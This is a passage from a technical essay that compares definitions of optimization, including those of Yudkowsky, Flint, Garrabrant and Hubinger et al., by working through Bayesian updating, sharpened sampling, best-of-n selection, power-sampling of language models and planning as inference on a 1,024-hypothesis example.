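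Let the baseline be the prior and the utility be the log-likelihood. Since the prior in the example is uniform, this is the same as the log posterior apart from a constant. The posterior certainly does as well as itself, so its score is at most $D(\text{prior}\,\|\,\text{posterior})$, or 3.16 bits. To find the exact score, we can use a formula from the theory of *bandits*, which concerns repeated choices between uncertain payoffs. *The Single-Copy Quantum Bandit Is Classical* (2026) gives it for finite sets. If $m$ is the required average utility, the least disturbance is

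$$\max_{\lambda}\; \sum_h p(h)\,\log_2\!\big(1-\lambda\,(u(h)-m)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \frac{1}{u_{\max}-m}$$

The search over 1,024 probabilities becomes a search over the single number $\lambda$, which *Asymptotic optimality theory of confidence intervals of the mean* (2025) describes as easy to solve by standard methods. In the example, the maximum is at $\lambda \approx 0.338$, and the score is 2.02 bits. By this measure, more than a third of the disturbance in a correct Bayesian update is wasted.

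The distribution that achieves 2.02 bits gives $h_1$ a probability of 75%, the 1,007 poor hypotheses 24% and the sixteen decent ones only 1% altogether, which is less than they had under the prior. It has the same average log-likelihood as the posterior, but no one who had seen the data should believe it. It scores well because $D(p\,\|\,p')$ averages over the prior, which has 98% of its weight on the poor hypotheses, so the divergence depends mainly on how much probability they lose.

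Certainty in $h_1$ has an infinite score. It has a higher average log-likelihood than any other distribution, and it rules out hypotheses that the prior allows, so the divergence is infinite. The posterior is an even mixture of certainty in $h_1$ and a distribution over the other hypotheses that also improves on the prior. A convex-linear measure would give this mixture an infinite score, but the posterior's score is finite, so the measure is not convex-linear.

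### Reversing the divergence

The result is much more natural if we measure disturbance by $D(p'\,\|\,p)$, with the new distribution first. The posterior then has the smallest disturbance of any distribution whose expected log-likelihood is at least as high as its own. To prove this, let $L$ be the likelihood, $c$ the denominator of Bayes' rule, and $q$ any distribution.

1. Rearranging the formula for the evidence lower bound gives $D(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log_2 L] - \log_2 c + D(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$.
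2. If $q$ is the posterior, the last term is zero, so $D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[\log_2 L] - \log_2 c$.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$D(q\,\|\,\text{prior}) - D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}) = \big(\mathbb{E}_q[\log_2 L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[\log_2 L]\big) + D(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$$

If $q$ has at least as high an expected log-likelihood as the posterior, neither term on the right can be negative. Any such $q$ other than the posterior therefore diverges more from the prior than the posterior does. For example, the strange distribution from the previous subsection diverges from the prior by 6.72 bits in this direction, compared with 6.04 for the posterior.

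With this change, Garrabrant's measure gives the posterior a score equal to its information gain, and none of the update is wasted. Certainty in $h_1$ scores 10 bits instead of infinity. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) derives the general rule that, in this extreme case, the least divergence needed to reach the best possible value is minus the logarithm of that value's baseline probability. The reversed measure therefore agrees with Yudkowsky's when the best outcome is certain.

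A drawback of reversing the divergence is that the measure is no longer continuous in the utilities. Suppose the likelihood of $h_2$ rises until it equals that of $h_1$. While it is still slightly lower, certainty in $h_1$ scores 10 bits. Once the two are equal, that score drops to 9 bits because an even split between $h_1$ and $h_2$ does just as well. The original direction avoids this particular jump because it gives an infinite score both before and after.

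Developers also usually use the reversed direction when they train a language model to produce highly rated answers without changing it too much, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Garrabrant's idea doesn't require KL divergence, but there is a good reason to use it for inference. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether we process two readings together or one after the other. Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry*, point out that if we replace the KL divergence from the prior with another f-divergence, the updates lose this property. They also note, as a limitation of KL divergence, that no finite disturbance can raise a hypothesis's probability above zero if it started at zero.

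### A definition with adjustable power

The measures above give a number to a distribution that some process has already produced. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a rule for producing distributions. The paper, from Dovetail, studies what happens when a powerful agent optimizes for something slightly different from human values. The rule takes three inputs: an *optimizing power* $k \ge 0$, a value function $g$ that assigns a number to each state, and a prior $p$ that gives every region of the state space some probability. It returns a new distribution $\Omega_k$ and must meet four conditions:

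1. At $k = 0$, the distribution is the prior.
2. The expected value of $g$ never falls as $k$ increases.
3. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability that $g$ exceeds any given level below its maximum approaches 1.
4. As $k$ grows without limit, the expected value of $g$ approaches its maximum.

Cross and colleagues name the *Boltzmann optimizer* as an example for finite sets, without proving that it qualifies. It reweights the prior:

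$$\Omega_k(h) = \frac{p(h)\,e^{k g(h)}}{Z_k}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{h'} p(h')\,e^{k g(h')}$$

If $g$ is the natural logarithm of the likelihood, then $e^{kg}$ is the likelihood raised to the power $k$. At $k = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule. At $k = 2$, it gives the posterior from counting the same data twice, and at $k = 0.5$, each observation counts for half. Statisticians already use $k$ as a weight. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, uses it to set how much the loss counts relative to staying close to the prior.

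We can now check the four conditions for any real-valued $g$ on a finite set.

**Condition 1.** When $k = 0$, every factor $e^{kg}$ equals 1. The prior's probabilities add up to 1, so $Z_0 = 1$ and $\Omega_0 = p$.

**Condition 2.** Differentiating the formula for $\Omega_k(h)$ gives $\Omega_k(h)\,(g(h) - \mathbb{E}_k[g])$, where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average under $\Omega_k$. Each hypothesis gains probability if its value is above the current average and loses it otherwise. The average therefore changes at the rate

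$$\frac{d}{dk}\mathbb{E}_k[g] = \sum_h g(h)\,\Omega_k(h)\,\big(g(h)-\mathbb{E}_k[g]\big) = \mathrm{Var}_k(g) \ge 0$$

*Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) gives the same fact in another form: the first two derivatives of $\ln Z_k$ are the mean and the variance.

**Condition 3.** Let $h^*$ be a hypothesis with the highest value $g^*$, and choose any level $M$ below $g^*$. For a hypothesis with value at most $M$, the ratio of its probability to that of $h^*$ is at most

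$$\frac{p(h)}{p(h^*)}\,e^{-k(g^*-M)}$$

This shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, and because there are finitely many such hypotheses, their total probability does too. The prior must give $h^*$ a positive probability, or the ratio would be undefined.

**Condition 4.** Let $g_{\min}$ be the lowest value of $g$ and $\epsilon$ the probability that $g$ is at most $M$. The average is then at least $(1-\epsilon)M + \epsilon\,g_{\min}$. As $k$ grows, $\epsilon$ approaches zero, so the average eventually exceeds any number below $M$. Since $M$ can be as close to $g^*$ as we like, the average approaches $g^*$.

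The running example meets every assumption. The prior is positive everywhere and the data have positive likelihood under every hypothesis, so $g$ is always finite. The paper also requires $g$ to be Borel measurable, which is true of every function on a finite set. Bayesian updating is therefore an optimizer by this definition, and its power is the weight it gives to the data.

| $k$ | $h_1$ | Sixteen decent hypotheses | 1,007 poor ones | Information gain |
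|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 98.3% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 19.1% | 75.6% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 6.04 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 0.004% | 9.61 |

### Where the proof needs more care

If the data rule out a hypothesis completely, its log-likelihood is minus infinity, which the definition doesn't allow. We can remove such hypotheses first and renormalize the prior, but the starting point at $k = 0$ is then the trimmed prior rather than the original.

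Continuous unknowns need further assumptions. The total $Z_k$ has to stay finite, and reweighting the prior has to be able to concentrate probability at the maximum. For example, if $g$ has its highest value at one isolated point with zero prior probability, no value of $k$ will move probability there. A likelihood that is continuous, bounded above and positive everywhere avoids both problems.

The variational example with the single reading $y = 4$ satisfies all four conditions, which we can verify directly even though its log-likelihood has no lower limit. With weight $k$, the posterior is normal with mean $4k/(1+k)$ and variance $2/(1+k)$. The average log-likelihood is 4.5 nats below its maximum at $k = 0$ and 1.25 nats below at $k = 1$, and the gap shrinks toward zero as $k$ grows.

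### What optimizing power measures

An ordinary Bayesian update has optimizing power $k = 1$ whatever the data. If the data are useless, the posterior equals the prior and the information gain is 0, but the power is still 1. Collecting more data doesn't raise $k$ either, because it changes the likelihood function instead of its weight. The value of $k$ also depends on the units of $g$, since halving $g$ and doubling $k$ gives the same distribution. Optimizing power measures how strongly a rule responds to its target, while information gain measures how far the distribution moved.

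Conditions 3 and 4 describe rules at unlimited power, which ordinary updating never approaches. The difference matters when $g$ contains a mistake. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world with no perfect state, getting the value of a single state wrong can lead a powerful optimizer to the worst outcome. We can make a similar mistake in the running example by giving $h_{500}$ a likelihood 5% higher than that of $h_1$. Then $h_{500}$ gets about 34% of the probability at $k = 1$, and nearly all of it as $k$ grows.

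The definition also covers another of the paper's examples, a rule that jumps straight to the best state for every $k$ above zero. Applied to log-likelihoods, that rule is a hypothesis search that ignores the prior. The search and the Bayesian update therefore both count as optimizers under the definition, even though only the Bayesian update represents uncertainty.

Cross and colleagues intend the states to be states of the world, and the new distribution to be the result of an agent's actions. The four conditions don't require this, so the definition, like Yudkowsky's measure, can't distinguish a forecaster from a heater. If a thermometer reading leaves a forecaster 90% sure that a room is at 20 degrees, the new distribution can be the same as if a heater had a 90% probability of bringing the room to 20 degrees, starting from the same prior.

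KL divergence has the same limitation. It compares two distributions but does not show which one describes the room and which describes someone's beliefs about it. Leon Lang, who reviewed Wentworth's post, noted that machine learning usually adjusts a model to match the world, while Wentworth's agent adjusts the world to match a model.

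## Hypothesis search: where sampling turns into maximizing

Cross and colleagues' definition covers both a Bayesian update and a search for the single best hypothesis. A range of methods lies between the two, and we can often move along it by changing one number in a program.

### Raising the posterior to a power

One way to do this is to *sharpen* the posterior, which means raising every probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. Powers above 1 favour the hypotheses that are already more probable. Since the prior in the running example is uniform, sharpening gives the same distributions as increasing the optimizing power $k$. With a non-uniform prior, sharpening would also raise the prior to the power $\alpha$.

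Raising the ratio $r$ to the power $\alpha$ before the accept-or-reject step is the only change a Metropolis walk needs to sample from the sharpened posterior.

| $\alpha$ | $h_1$ | Sixteen decent hypotheses | 1,007 poor ones | Average visit to $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1,023 steps |
| 2 | 96% | 4% | 0.004% | about 26,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost 0 | about 10 million |

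At $h_1$, the walk accepts a proposed move to $h_2$ with probability 1/20 when $\alpha = 1$, 1/400 when $\alpha = 2$ and 1/160,000 when $\alpha = 4$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the walk stops accepting worse hypotheses and becomes a hill climber, and the excursions that made a single chain hard to classify under Flint's definition disappear. At $\alpha = 4$, the target set is $h_1$ alone, even if we allow the chain to be outside the set only 0.1% of the time.

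Sharpening has a larger effect when there are many unknowns. In the earlier example with 300 yes-or-no questions, a posterior sample had about 30 unlikely answers and was almost never the best hypothesis. At $\alpha = 2$, a sample has 3.7 unlikely answers on average and is the best hypothesis 2.5% of the time. At $\alpha = 4$, it is the best hypothesis 96% of the time.

A walk that starts at a high power can get stuck. Suppose the walk can move only between neighbouring hypotheses, and every path from $h_2$ to $h_1$ goes through one of the poor ones. A poor hypothesis is about 250 times less probable than $h_2$, so the walk accepts a step to it about one time in 250 at $\alpha = 1$, but only about one time in 4 billion at $\alpha = 4$. *Simulated annealing* avoids this by starting at a low power, where the walk crosses such gaps easily, and raising it gradually. The result is a posterior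 sampler if we stop at $\alpha = 1$ and let the walk settle, and a search for the best hypothesis if we keep raising the power.

### Best of n

*Best-of-n* selection draws $n$ candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With $n = 1$ it is plain sampling, and with a very large $n$ it almost always returns the best hypothesis. For draws from the prior in the running example, the chance of finding $h_1$ is

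$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1023}{1024}\right)^n$$

which is 63% for $n = 1{,}024$. The other 37% of the time, the method almost always returns one of the sixteen decent hypotheses.

With $n = 710$, best-of-n returns $h_1$ half the time, as a posterior sampler does. But it returns one of the sixteen in nearly all the remaining runs, and one of the poor hypotheses in less than one in 100,000 runs. No value of $n$ reproduces the posterior, because best-of-n, like Yudkowsky's score, uses only the ranking of the hypotheses.

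We can also draw the candidates from the posterior. The best of two is then $h_1$ 75% of the time, and the best of four is $h_1$ 94% of the time.

Developers use best-of-n to improve a language model's answers, and they often calculate the KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the error in this formula can be arbitrarily large. For 1,024 prior draws in the running example, the formula gives 8.6 bits, but the true divergence is 7.6 bits. The formula's value keeps growing with $n$, but the true divergence can't exceed 10 bits, the value it would have if $h_1$ were certain to be chosen.

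### When sampling is easier than maximizing

Results about speed show that sampling and maximizing can differ enormously in difficulty, so it can be misleading to treat them as one activity at different strengths. These methods do connect the two smoothly, and the mathematics is similar. *From Optimization to Sampling Through Gradient Flows*, by García Trillos, Hosseini and Sanz-Alonso, presents both as movement down a slope, with optimization moving a point and Langevin sampling moving a distribution.

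Suppose one of $2^{300}$ hypotheses is twice as probable as each of the others, and the only way to find it is to check hypotheses one at a time. A program that returns a random hypothesis is then an almost perfect posterior sampler, but finding the best hypothesis takes about $2^{299}$ checks on average. The sampler is fast because it almost never has to return the best hypothesis.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, proved a result of this kind for continuous unknowns. As before, let $f$ be minus the log of the posterior density. The result has two main conditions:

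1. The slope of $f$ changes at a limited rate, $L$.
2. Outside a ball of radius $R$, $f$ curves upward like a bowl (it is *strongly convex*). Inside the ball, it can have many separate valleys.

If $L$ and $R$ are fixed, the number of steps that Langevin sampling needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, $d$. An optimizer that can evaluate $f$ and its derivatives at any point still needs, in the worst case, on the order of $(LR^2/\epsilon)^{d/2}$ evaluations to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The proof packs exponentially many small balls into the region and puts the global minimum in one of them. An optimizer has to find that ball, but a sampler doesn't, because the ball holds very little probability.

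The bound on sampling time contains the factor $e^{32LR^2}$, so it grows quickly with the size of the irregular region. It stays polynomial in $d$ only if $LR^2$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $d$. If $R = 0$, sampling is slower than gradient descent. Ma and colleagues say that, for constant $L$, sampling is also slower once $R$ is at least $d$.

Annealing doesn't avoid the lower bound. To come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum with reasonable probability, a sampler needs a power of roughly $d/\epsilon$. Multiplying $f$ by that power also multiplies $L$, so the factor $e^{32LR^2}$ becomes exponential in $d$.

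The same pattern appeared when Ma and colleagues estimated the centres of overlapping clusters. With 10 or more dimensions, a standard optimization method, expectation–maximization, needed too many gradient evaluations to measure. Langevin sampling converged within 1,500 evaluations in 32 dimensions.

Kunal Talwar's *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (2019) gives a simpler case. If a function on a ball of radius 1 changes by no more than the distance moved, its values differ by at most 2 across the ball. We can therefore draw random points and accept each with a probability that depends on its value, which gives an exact sample after at most about $e^2 \approx 7$ tries on average, in any number of dimensions. Finding the minimum of such a function to within 0.01 in 20 dimensions, however, can take about $10^{28}$ evaluations.

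Optimizing can also be easier than sampling. Talwar constructed functions that are easy to minimize but *NP-hard* to sample from at high powers, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An optimizer needs to find only one minimum, while a sampler has to find all the important ones and weight them correctly. For some of these functions, sampling is efficient at every power below a threshold and NP-hard at every power above it.

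Sampling and maximizing are therefore different tasks, even though sampling at a high enough power does both. For the auditor, this means a good posterior sampler may be unable to find the best hypothesis. Raising the power in its code would change the distribution it targets, but the program might never reach that new distribution.

### Sharpened language models

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applied sharpening to language models. A language model assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every possible text $x$, so whole answers take the place of hypotheses. Reinforcement learning makes models better at mathematics and coding, and some researchers suspect it does this mainly by concentrating probability on answers the original model already favoured. Karan and Du tested whether sampling from $p^\alpha$, without further training, could give similar gains.

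Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the *temperature*, the usual way to make a model's output less random, which sharpens the choice of each *token* (a word or part of a word) separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. At $\alpha = 2$, sharpening whole answers makes the first word more likely, because its weight is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second word's is $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$. Sharpening only the opening word makes the second more likely, because the weights are then $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$.

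The algorithm builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it repeats the following steps ten times:

1. Choose a random position in the answer so far.
2. Rewrite everything from that position onward, using the same model at a low temperature. Let $x$ be the old text, $x'$ the new text and $q(x' \mid x)$ the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$.
3. Accept the new text with probability

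$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which extends the Metropolis rule to proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. With $\alpha = 4$, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on mathematics problems.

Karan and Du compared it with training on mathematics problems using GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, HumanEval contains programming problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with one answer per question.

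| Model and benchmark | Original | Low temperature | Sharpened | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
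| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Sharpening nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming for all three models. But low temperature alone accounts for much of the gain, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The 60-point lead over GRPO for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval is also weak evidence about sampling, because GRPO had made that model worse.

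Later work made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026), for example, develops many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies those with the largest weights. It matched or beat the original algorithm in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

Two studies from October 2026 reach more sceptical conclusions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the original algorithm improved on ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 by only 2.35 to 3.50 points on MATH500. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it gave no consistent gain and scored about 5 to 14 points below reinforcement learning.

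*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Abiel Malkani Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that these programs don't sample from the sharpened distribution. At high powers, the Metropolis–Hastings chain accepted proposals almost exactly as a greedy hill climber would, and stagnated instead of exploring. In a run of *Power-SMC* with 64 partial answers, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings among them. A version of best-of-n that periodically copied the likeliest partial answers scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, close to the 70.6% for *Power-SMC*.

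They also trained models to match the sharpened distribution by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which is variational inference with a sharpened target. This produced the best scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. But when they trained the original Qwen2.5-7B this way, its answers became very short, because every additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. The less accurate samplers avoided this problem because they did not converge.

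Sharpening can also hurt when the user combines several answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that the usual scores don't measure how a method distributes probability across lines of reasoning and final answers. Suppose twelve derivations with probability 0.05 each lead to the right answer, and one with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many samples will pick it. At $\alpha = 2$, the right answer's share drops to 16%, so the vote will pick the wrong answer.

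These experiments matter for classifying programs because the chain's behaviour in practice differs from what its code suggests. In theory, the chain samples from $p^4$ if it runs long enough, but in runs of practical length it behaves like a search for a likely answer. An auditor who classified it by its eventual target would miss that search-like behaviour.

### Internal search with an explicit objective

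Another definition of an optimizer, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), is based on the algorithm a system runs. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or similar items for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Learning and planning algorithms qualify, but a bottle cap does not because it runs no search, although its designer did.

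We can apply the three parts of this definition to methods of inference, which the paper doesn't do.

| Program | What it searches | Explicit objective? | Looks for high scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis search | Hypotheses | Yes, likelihood times prior | Yes |
| Metropolis walk, $\alpha = 1$ | Hypotheses | Yes, the same | Partly |
| Metropolis walk, $\alpha = 4$ | Hypotheses | Yes, raised to a power | Almost entirely |
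| Gradient ascent on the ELBO | Parameter values | Sometimes only its slope | Yes |
| Formula for the posterior, run once | Nothing | No | No |

Hypothesis search fits the definition completely. The Metropolis accept step also computes an explicit score for each candidate, but it accepts some moves to lower scores as well as every move to a higher one. Once the chain has converged, upward and downward moves are equally common. This is still true at $\alpha = 4$, but both are then so rare that the walk almost always stays at $h_1$. The definition doesn't specify how strongly a search must favour high scores, so we can't identify a power at which the sampler becomes an optimizer.

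Variational inference fits the definition well if we take its search space to be the parameters of the approximation, but a program that performs it may not represent its objective. The earlier update, $m \leftarrow m + 0.1(2 - m)$, never computes the ELBO. Another program could calculate the ELBO, differentiate it and make exactly the same updates. Under a strict reading, only the second program is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues probably intend to include both, since they count learning algorithms in general.

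This definition and Flint's each include a system that the other excludes. A search that checks all 1,024 hypotheses once and stops meets this definition because it has an explicit objective, but it fails Flint's because it won't correct its output if someone overwrites it. The looped formula for the posterior does correct its output, so it meets Flint's definition, but it fails this one because it doesn't search. The trained network with one weight isn't an optimizer under either definition.

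In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on internal structure. Suppose a system learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. If we then move the arrow, the system might go to the exit or to the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. Hubinger argued that we need to know what happens inside a system to predict how it will generalize.

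Likewise, a predictor that searches over hypotheses and scores them by their fit to the data will keep doing so on unfamiliar data, whereas a collection of learned shortcuts may fail. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about objectives that generalize to the real world, but a system can meet their definition with an objective that concerns only the accuracy of its predictions. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent, unsafe objective.

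### Why looking for a true theory is selection without control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition, which covers selection but not control. A guided missile may steer using explicit formulas without searching, so it isn't an optimizer under this definition, even though it hits a small target in the world.

Hypothesis search is a typical selection process. Checking $h_2$ doesn't change the score of $h_1$, and the program can examine a thousand bad hypotheses and lose only computing time. For a controller, every action counts toward the result. Demski illustrates this with the *multi-armed bandit*, a repeated choice between gambles with unknown odds. The odds never change, but it is still a control problem because the player receives the actual winnings or losses from every trial.

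A search for a true theory cannot affect which of the 1,024 hypotheses is true, because that was settled before the program started. The probability that $h_1$ is true stays at 50% whether the search returns $h_1$ or $h_{500}$. By contrast, when a thermostat turns on the heating, it makes the room more likely to reach the desired temperature.

A commenter on *Selection vs Control* argued that a search takes place within a model, so if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything in its environment. In the running example, if the truth isn't among the 1,024 hypotheses, the search still returns $h_1$ with a perfect score of 10 bits.

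An efficient search involves some control, because each evaluation uses computing time that the program can't get back, so the choice of what to check next matters. Demski describes such a program as containing a controller whose goal is to find the target quickly. In the running example, a good controller might find $h_1$ in 20 checks instead of 512. The controller affects the computation but has no effect on which hypothesis is true.

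If the program can choose experiments as well as hypotheses, it is acting in the world even if it is only meant to find out which theory is true, because running an experiment uses equipment and alters its surroundings. The argument also assumes that the program's output can't affect whether the selected hypothesis is true. It doesn't apply to a search over actions, since carrying out the selected action changes the world.

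## The same sampler applied to plans

A Metropolis walk needs only a score for each item on a list, and the items can be actions as well as theories. Suppose a box has a lock with ten two-position switches, giving 1,024 possible codes. A detective examines the wear on the switches and computes a posterior with the same numbers as the running example, where $h_i$ is now the hypothesis that code $i$ opens the lock.

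If the detective wants to open the box, they can choose from a second list of 1,024 items, each a plan for opening it. Plan $a_i$ is to set the switches to code $i$ and pull the handle. Using Bayesian methods to choose from a list of plans is called *planning as inference*.

### Conditioning on success

An early version, *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003), treats actions as unknowns with a prior and computes their posterior given that the goal is reached within a fixed number of steps. *Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes the procedure as assuming that reward will come and then finding the actions that make this assumption most plausible. The paper compares the procedure to Bayesian theories of vision, in which the brain infers from an image what in the world produced it.

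For the lock, we can give every plan a prior probability of 1/1,024. Plan $a_i$ succeeds exactly when $h_i$ is true, so its chance of success is the posterior probability of $h_i$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(a_i \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid a_i)\times\frac{1}{1{,}024}}{\sum_j P(\text{success} \mid a_j)\times\frac{1}{1{,}024}} = P(h_i \mid D)$$

because the success chances of the 1,024 plans add up to 1. The posterior over plans is therefore the posterior over codes, number for number.

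A plan drawn from this posterior opens the box 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random plan and 50% for plan 1. Spreading probability over several codes is correct for a forecast, but it wastes attempts when the aim is to open the box.

Many goals come in degrees, so we need a version with a utility $u(a)$ for each plan. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gets one by inventing a yes-or-no variable for success and tying its probability to the reward:

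1. Let $P(\text{success} \mid a) = e^{u(a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a positive number called the temperature. The utility must be zero or negative, since a probability can't exceed 1. If it has an upper limit, we can subtract that limit from every utility to ensure this.
2. Multiply by the prior $p(a)$ and divide by the total, as Bayes' rule requires:

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{u(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} p(a')\,e^{u(a')/\beta}$$

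This is the Boltzmann optimizer again, with an optimizing power of $1/\beta$. For the lock, let the utility be the natural logarithm of the chance of success. The utility is −0.69 for plan 1, −3.69 for each of the next sixteen and −9.22 for the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the posterior above. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 is equivalent to sharpening the posterior with a power of 2, and a sampled plan opens the box 48% of the time.

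### The same formula from reinforcement learning

We can also reach this formula without mentioning success as evidence. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning to produce texts that earn a high reward, while subtracting a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In terms of plans, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[u] - \beta\,D(q\,\|\,p)$$

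with the KL divergence in nats. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this is variational inference. Dividing $J$ by $\beta$ gives the evidence lower bound, with $u/\beta$ in place of the log-likelihood. The identity we derived for that bound therefore becomes

$$J(q) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $\pi(a) = p(a)\,e^{u(a)/\beta}/Z$ is the posterior over plans. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, the best choice is $q = \pi$. For the lock with $\beta = 1$, the values are:

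| How we choose the plan | Average utility | Penalty | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the prior | −9.12 | 0 | −9.12 |
| Draw from the posterior | −2.74 | 4.19 | −6.93 |
| Always use plan 1 | −0.69 | 6.93 | −7.62 |

Without the penalty, always using plan 1 would score highest. Korbak and colleagues call the corresponding failure in language models *distribution collapse*, in which the model produces only the few texts with the highest reward. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. They also argue that inference explains the method's success better than reward maximization does. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades models, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well.

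The policy that maximizes penalized reward and the posterior are the same distribution at the optimum, which is where training would end up if it converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such limiting results only suggestive of what happens in practice, where an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

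### Wishful thinking about luck

Planning differs from ordinary inference when an action has uncertain results. Suppose we can open the box with a drill or a file. The file always works but takes hours, so its reward is −2. The drill is quick and has a reward of 0 if it works, but half the time it destroys the contents, for a reward of −100.

With $\beta = 1$, the chance of "success" is about 0.5 for the drill and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ for the file. If the two tools start with equal probability, conditioning on success raises the drill's probability to 79%, although its average reward is −50. The posterior also makes it almost certain that the drill will work cleanly. Levine explains that the calculation treats luck as partly under the planner's control. The remedy is to fix the probabilities of the drill's results and vary only the choice of tool. The weights are then $e^{-50}$ for the drill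 and $e^{-2}$ for the file, and the drill's probability falls below one in $10^{20}$.

This is a difference between learning about the past and planning. If someone drilled the box yesterday and the contents survived, we should conclude that the drill worked cleanly, but drawing the same conclusion about tomorrow's drilling is wishful thinking.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) show more generally, in *What type of inference is planning?*, that planning and the usual kinds of inference solve the same variational problem with different entropy terms. Unlike planning, ordinary posterior inference gives credit for randomness in the actions. In the lock example, removing that credit turns the posterior sampler into a search that always returns plan 1. They conclude that the usual kinds of inference are adequate for planning only when the results of actions involve little randomness.

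These corrections affect how we should score plans and whether we should sample from them or pick the best. They don't help us tell whether a program is a planner by looking at its sampler, because once every item has a score, the program processes the list the same way whatever the items represent.

### Renaming the hypotheses

A Metropolis walk on the 1,024 plans with $\beta = 1$ has the same return times, target sets and scores in bits as we calculated for hypotheses, because the code for the two walks differs only in a comment.

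Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* describes the general case, in which the same methods compute a posterior over states when processing sensor data and a posterior over actions when choosing what to do. This leads to an argument about definitions that neither Flint nor Yudkowsky makes, but that follows from what their definitions take as input.

1. Flint's definition uses a system's states and dynamics. Yudkowsky's uses an outcome, an ordering and a baseline distribution.
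2. The theory-finder and the planner have the same states, dynamics, ordering and baseline, apart from the names of the items.
3. If a definition uses nothing else, it must classify both programs the same way.
4. One program finds out which code opens the lock, and the other chooses what to do to the lock.

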